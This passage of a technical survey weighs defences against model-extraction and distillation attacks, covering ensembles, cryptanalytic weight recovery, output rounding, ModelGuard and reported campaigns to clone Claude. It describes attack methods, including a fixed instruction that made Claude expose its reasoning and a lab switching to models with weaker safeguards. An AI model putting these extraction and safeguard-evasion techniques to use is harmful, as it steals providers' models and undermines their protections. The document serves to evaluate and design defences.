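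An ensemble that selects one member to answer each query loses this protection. In the small example, each answer lies on one of two lines, so the attacker can sort the answers by direction. In the larger one, the attacker could collect about 2,100 logit vectors from each member without knowing which member produced each vector. If the spaces spanned by the four members' vectors are linearly independent, a linear combination of answers can equal zero only if each member's part of it equals zero. The attacker can therefore use the linear relations among the vectors to group them by member, then recover each member's last layer from its group.

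Random selection complicates the attack, because the attacker assembles each logit vector from thousands of queries and different members would answer them. The attacker can keep two reference tokens in every query and use the difference between their logits to identify the member. That leaves room for three new tokens per query instead of four. The attacker must send each query 8.3 times on average to get a response from all four members, which gives the 284 million queries in the table.

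Averaging probabilities is a stronger defence because it breaks the linear relation the attack depends on. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that, for a single model, the logarithms of the ratios between token probabilities are a linear function of the hidden state. The logarithm of an average is not linear in this way, as the earlier example with raw outputs of 0 and 4 showed. The converted answers therefore no longer have to lie in a space of *kh* dimensions, even with two members.

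The ensemble's outputs still lie on a curved surface with at most *kh* dimensions, which an adaptive attacker might try to measure. Khilar did this in a toy model by examining small neighbourhoods of points, and found seven or eight dimensions. The true number was eight, and the linear method reported 40. An attacker would struggle to find enough neighbouring points in a language model, because there are thousands of dimensions and prompts can't vary by tiny amounts.

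Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many internal sub-networks. They aren't ensembles in the sense used here. All the experts feed the same final layer, so the rank stays at *h*. NightVision's average error on these models was only 9%.

### Cloning through the answers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers from its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns that month, according to Lawfare.

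Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports larger numbers, from campaigns by seven China-based laboratories. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. Alibaba's total is more than the 102 million queries derived above for the last layers of four averaged models.

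Much of this effort went into obtaining the reasoning that Claude writes before its final answer. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude include its reasoning in the visible answer, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Another laboratory tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

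These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, but US agencies have made similar accusations against five of the same companies. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) list the models from which each company collected answers. DeepSeek's list has twelve models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, whose answers the agencies say it used to train R1 and V3.

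Serving several models seems to do little to hinder cloning, since the cloning companies deliberately sought out several. A student model can learn from a mixture of teachers as long as their answers are good. Changing the model doesn't help much either. When Anthropic released a new one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Having several models to choose from can even help an attacker. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu considered weaker.

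The evidence is indirect, because these attackers could choose each model by name. In no known test has an attacker tried to clone a hidden ensemble of language models trained to disagree, as EDM's members are. But the attackers mostly requested ordinary, valuable work such as coding and data analysis. Every member of an ensemble would have to do that work well for honest customers, so they would have little room to disagree.

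The laboratories rely on other measures. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, blocks requests that its classifiers identify as distillation, requires some users to verify their identity, and shows summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This resembles a selecting ensemble, except that the customer's behaviour determines the answer instead of a hash. Its success depends on the provider identifying the distillers and on the distillers not noticing the change. The agencies report that the cloning companies already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

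## What adaptive attackers did to other extraction defences

No known attack was designed to recover an ensemble's parameters, so any claim that ensembles resist such attacks is based on attacks built for other targets. Several defences for single networks were once supported by the same kind of evidence. Researchers have since adapted attacks to those defences, and the results help in judging how far to trust an untested claim about ensembles.

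### Making neurons alike

Cryptanalytic extraction measures one neuron at a time. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to prevent this by training the neurons in a layer to have similar weights. They reasoned that if two neurons switched on and off together, an attacker would measure a mixture of both. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 .$$

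Here $w_i$ is the list of weights entering neuron *i*, and λ sets how strongly training pulls the chosen pairs of neurons together. They argued that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attack can't recover later layers without it. The defence adds no computation when the service answers queries.

On networks trained to read handwritten digits (MNIST), the penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The existing attack took 14 minutes to 4 hours on unprotected networks and failed on every protected one within a 48-hour limit. Kurian and Aysu acknowledged that the attack still ran in polynomial time and their defence didn't improve theoretical security.

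Wu and colleagues then showed that similar neurons rarely switch together during the attack. At a critical point *x* of neuron *i*, a step of size ε in direction δ also switches neuron *j* only if

$$|z_j(x)| < \varepsilon\, |w_j \cdot \delta| ,$$

where $z_j(x)$ is neuron *j*'s sum at *x*. Suppose one neuron computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4 and a near-copy computes 2.02*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4.1. At (2, 0) the first sum is zero and the second is −0.06. A step of 0.001 along *x*₁ changes the second sum by only 0.002, so the copy doesn't switch. The step would have to be about 0.03.

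Wu and colleagues tried 1,571 directions around each critical point in six protected networks. No probe switched more than one first-layer neuron at steps of about 0.00003 or less, but up to 3.4% of probes did at steps of 0.001.

Even making the neurons identical wouldn't hide their signature. If two neurons both have incoming weights (2, 1), and their outgoing weights are 3 and 5, the slopes change by 8 × (2, 1) = (16, 8) where the neurons switch, which is still a ratio of 2 to 1. Kurian and Aysu illustrate their defence with two identical neurons and call the mixed signature incorrect, but their formula gives the correct ratio in that case.

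The attack failed because of its rule for grouping critical points by neuron. The rule divides each signature by one of its entries, then counts how many entries match between signatures. In the version that Wu and colleagues examined, ten matches out of 784 entries were enough to group two points, however much the other entries differed. Similar neurons often passed this test, and a single false match joined two whole groups. The rule made no false links in an unprotected network with 64 neurons per layer, but in a protected network of the same size it made 50,074 and mixed up all 64 first-layer neurons. The attack then found fewer groups than there were neurons, and kept collecting critical points until its time ran out.

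SimBreak, the attack by Wu and colleagues, replaces this rule. For two measured lists of weights *u* and *v*, it finds the one scale *c* that brings *v* closest to *u* across all the entries they share, then computes the remaining mismatch *D*:

$$c = \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad D = \frac{\lVert u - c\,v \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert} .$$

For example, the first three entries of (2, 4, 6, 9) are twice those of (1, 2, 3, 4), but the fourth is not. The best single scale multiplies (2, 4, 6, 9) by 0.467 and leaves a mismatch of 5.8%. Two measurements of the same neuron should match far more closely, since the largest relative error in the recovered weights was about one part in five million. SimBreak also checks that the biases agree at the same scale. This separates neurons such as (1, 0.5; −2) and (1, 0.5; −3), which have identical weights but different, parallel critical surfaces.

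With the new rule, the attack recovered 100% of the first-layer signatures in all six networks, up from 0%. It needed only 27 to 200 critical points per network.

Wu and colleagues did not recover the signs or any later layer. Similar neurons could still make the signs harder to find, as Kurian and Aysu had expected. If the weight vectors of two neurons are 0.01 radians apart, moving the input in a direction that changes one neuron's sum but not the other's changes that sum about a hundredth as much as an equal step in the most effective direction. By this rough derivation, the attacker loses 6.6 bits of precision, but 64-bit outputs would probably still be precise enough.

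### Members that descend from one base model

A provider can save training time by retraining altered copies of one base model, as Morphence does. If the service averages the outputs of five such copies, the joined network contains five near-copies of each neuron in the base model. A provider who tested this ensemble with the older attack might see the same 48-hour failure and attribute it to the ensemble.

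Nobody appears to have tried SimBreak on an ensemble, but its rule should be able to separate the copies. If their weights differ by 1%, the mismatch is about 50,000 times the largest error Wu and colleagues reported. The rule should also avoid the false matches that an averaged ensemble's zero blocks can cause in deeper layers, because zeros shared by two neurons add nothing to the fitted scale. Close copies put several bends near one another, so the attacker has to take shorter steps and loses some precision.

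If retraining leaves the first layer unchanged, the ensemble has a shared trunk, and the attacker can treat each set of identical neurons as one. When the grouping is ambiguous, Wu and colleagues suggest trying each possible grouping, recovering the remaining layers and comparing the result with the target. This could become slow with many near-copies, but similar members also leave the attacker less to recover.

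### Rounding the outputs

Rounding a network's outputs can erase the tiny differences that the original attack measures. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, tested this by rounding outputs to multiples of $2^{1-N}$, where *N* is the number of bits. The attack succeeded on eight of nine small networks at 64 bits and on none at 32 bits. Rounding at 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion, so it appeared to protect the networks without making their outputs noticeably less accurate.

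They then adapted the attack by moving the probes as far apart as they could without crossing a bend. In the earlier example with 16-bit outputs, the true slope is 6. Two queries 0.01 apart give an estimate of 6.25, while two queries 0.4 apart, at (1.9, −0.3) and (1.9, 0.1), give 6.006.

The attacker doesn't know how far the linear region extends. The adapted attack starts with a short interval and quadruples it until the outputs at its ends differ by at least 64 rounding steps, which limits the slope's error to about 1.6%. If the output at the midpoint is too far from the average of the outputs at the two ends, the interval probably contains a bend, so the attack halves it.

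On networks with 20 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, this worked in all three trials at 18 bits or more and in none at 16. On networks twice as wide, it worked in two of three trials at 18 bits and one of three at 16. Noman and colleagues generously counted an extraction as useful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the target's output. The smallest errors at 32 bits were about 0.01%.

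Below the threshold, an interval long enough to span many rounding steps usually crosses a bend, and extra queries didn't help. On an 80–40–1 network with outputs rounded to 16 bits, the attack failed even with 31.5 million queries. Rounding to 16 bits changes the outputs by about five parts in a million, which most customers would never notice. But it may not protect every design. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers, the attack produced a copy with 11% error even at 8 bits.

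Rounding could work better on an averaged ensemble than on one network. By the derivation in the section on averaging, an attacker may need up to 2 log₂ *k* more bits of precision against *k* members, so an attack that works on one member at 18 bits could need about 22 for an average of four. Part of this benefit comes from size alone, because a single network with four times as many neurons would have as many bends. Rounding leaves nearly all labels unchanged, so it does little against attacks that use only labels.

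### A guarantee against a Bayesian attacker

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assumed from the start that the attacker would know the defence. Their method alters the probabilities a classifier returns but never changes which class is most likely. It also keeps the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities within a budget ε. The largest possible sum is 2.

One version, ModelGuard-W, chooses the change that would most mislead an attacker who trains on the answers as they arrive. The other, ModelGuard-S, makes the answers coarser. It keeps a list of earlier answers for each class and returns the first one within ε of the true answer. If there is none, it returns the true answer and adds it to the list. For example, if the list for "dog" begins with (0.05, 0.85, 0.10) and the next picture's true answer is (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), the total change would be 0.30. With ε set to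 1, the service returns the stored answer, and the attacker can't tell which true answer was replaced.

The strongest attacker in this setting takes each returned answer, works out every true answer that could have produced it, and trains on their average. This average is the Bayes estimate, which has the lowest expected squared error. Computing it fully would take too long, so Tang and colleagues tested an approximation that samples possible answers near the true one. This gives the simulated attacker some help, since a real one wouldn't know the true answer.

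The table shows clone accuracy in percent after attacks with 50,000 natural pictures. The "best attack" is the most successful one tested against each defence.

| Data set | Target's accuracy | No defence, best attack | ModelGuard-W, unadapted attack | ModelGuard-W, best attack | ModelGuard-S, best attack | Labels only, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.7 | 83.0 | 56.0 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
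| CUB200 (birds) | 82.2 | 71.3 | 32.1 | 67.7 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 53.1 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 87.9 | 75.1 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.2 |

ModelGuard-W seemed by far the better version against an unadapted attack, but the Bayesian attack undid most of its protection. ModelGuard-S resisted that attack better, about as well as returning only labels. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the clone's accuracy by only 2.5 points, because an attacker can learn that task well from labels.

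The information-theoretic guarantee concerns how accurately an attacker can reconstruct the true probabilities. For *N* queries and *C* classes, let *Y* be the true answers, $\hat Y$ the returned ones and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's reconstruction. Tang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde Y - Y \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\, h(Y \mid \hat Y)\right),$$

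where *h* is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the true answers remain once the attacker has seen the returned ones. The bound holds for any reconstruction method, but it is only as strong as *h* is large. Tang and colleagues use the number of stored answers as a stand-in for *h*, and don't prove that *h* stays large after many queries. All the true answers come from one fixed set of weights. If enough labels let an attacker recover those weights, as the hard-label attacks attempt to do, little uncertainty would remain and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

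The bound doesn't limit a clone's accuracy either, because a clone can choose the right class without matching the target's probabilities. Tang and colleagues derive a related bound on how close the attacker's weights can come to the target's, but they assume that the training loss varies smoothly with the weights.

Honest customers lose no accuracy on the most likely class, but they get less reliable probabilities. Tang and colleagues measured this by using the probabilities to detect unfamiliar pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed at 0.8 or above with budgets up to 0.75, and mostly above 0.7 with budgets up to 1.5. A service that returns only labels scores 0.5.

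Their tests also show why the same query should always get the same answer. When they returned the nearest stored answer instead of the first suitable one, some answers changed as the list grew. Sending every picture twice and averaging the replies cut the reconstruction error on the changed answers by 31% to 46%, though fewer than 5% of the answers had changed. An ensemble that picks a random member for every query is much less consistent. With a hash such as EDM's, exact repeats of a query get the same answer, but altered copies may not.

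### Why independent noise gives little protection

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) developed a statistical framework called Model Privacy to compare defences that alter a service's answers. It measures the attacker's expected error after *n* queries and the utility loss *U*, which is the average squared change in the answers honest customers receive. A defence is better if it causes the attacker a larger error at the same *U*.

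Independent random noise does poorly by this standard because it cancels out over many queries. If the attacker fits a polynomial of the right form, the error after *n* queries is roughly proportional to *U*/*n*. With *U* = 0.01, the error is on the order of 0.0001 after 100 queries and 0.000001 after 10,000, while honest customers still get the full noise in every answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, if the defender flips fewer than half of the labels at random, the attacker's error still falls as 1/*n*, the same rate as with no defence.

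A constant added to every answer doesn't cancel out. A constant of 0.1 also gives *U* = 0.01, and the attacker's error stays at about 0.01 however many queries they send. But the attacker's clone is then just as accurate as the service that customers pay for. An attacker who knows a few correct answers could also estimate the constant and subtract it.

The framework suggests why a larger ensemble may not be safer. If a service picks a member at random for each query, its answer is the members' mean plus an independent deviation, which averages out over many queries like any other independent noise. Adding members trained in the same way doesn't increase the deviation.

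Wang and colleagues recommend changing a model's answers in ways that depend on the queries and work together to mislead the attacker. They tested this on a model that detects hate speech. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a clone with 85% accuracy, although the original had trained on more than 100,000 sentences. Randomly shuffling the probabilities in some answers barely slowed the attack. Shifting every answer toward the most common class among the queries worked much better and produced clones that put nearly every sentence in the same class.

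That shift adds a single constant to one class's log-probability, so an attacker who knows the method could try to remove it using a few labelled sentences. Most of the theorems also assume that the attacker draws queries independently from the same source as honest customers, whereas cryptanalytic attackers choose each query based on earlier answers. Wang and colleagues leave the best defence against such attackers as an open problem.

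EDM's hash makes the changes depend on the query, which fits their recommendation better than random selection does. But EDM trains its members to agree on ordinary inputs. If attackers send the same kinds of query as customers, as the theorems assume, there is little disagreement to mislead attackers.

### A test for ensemble defences

A convincing test would attack the same ensemble in three ways: extracting the joined network, separating and extracting individual members, and training a clone. All three attacks should be adaptive and have the same limits on queries and computing time at every ensemble size. The results should include the successful attack that needed the fewest resources, whichever of the three it is, because an ensemble that is easy to clone protects only against someone who wants a member, even if its members are well hidden.

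Small networks would be enough to start with. Kurian and Aysu report that the existing attack extracts an unprotected 784–16–16–1 network trained on MNIST in about 1.2 million queries and 23 minutes. The table uses that figure to predict, under two hypotheses, the effort needed to extract ensembles that average up to eight such networks. The last column gives their measurements for single networks as wide as the joined network.

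| Members | Neurons per layer | Queries if cost grows in proportion to *k* | Queries if each added member doubles the cost | One network of the same width, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2 | 32 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 64 | 4.6 million | 9.3 million | 4.4 to 5.5 million |
| 8 | 128 | 9.3 million | 148 million | 10.4 to 12 million |

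(The widest single networks were trained on random data instead of MNIST.)

Distinguishing the hypotheses takes more than two members, but eight are enough. The single networks already show nearly proportional growth, so an ensemble benefits from more than its size only if extracting it takes clearly more work than the last column shows. A second control should be a single network with about the same number of weights. Eight members have 102,528 weights, and one 784–114–114–1 network has 102,486. The experimenters should also compare separately trained members with members made from one base model, since near-copies might defeat an old grouping rule without protecting the parameters.

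A time limit alone wouldn't show why an attack failed. If each added member doubled the running time, an attack on eight members would take about 50 hours and miss a 48-hour limit, but an attack would also miss the limit if the ensemble merely confused one step of the software. When an attack fails, the experimenters should therefore use their own access to the weights to find out which step failed. Wu and colleagues found the faulty grouping rule this way, by checking which neurons switched around each critical point.

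*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* offers a useful way to test defences against cloning. It sends the same queries to protected and unprotected versions of a language model and trains a new clone on each set of answers. It also trains clones on protected answers that the attacker has paraphrased, or translated into French and back, to see whether the defence still works. An attacker facing an image ensemble would instead average the answers to altered copies of each image or keep only the labels. Experimenters should report accuracy, fidelity and the number of queries together, since Oliynyk and colleagues found that many papers report too few of the relevant measures.

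The cloning test also needs a control that MISLEADER's experiments lacked, namely ordinary ensembles whose members have the same designs but no special training. An ensemble defence would pass if, at equal accuracy for customers, the best adapted attack needed clearly more resources against it than against either an ordinary ensemble or a single network that takes as much computation to run. That advantage would also have to grow with *k* to support the claim that more models mean more security.
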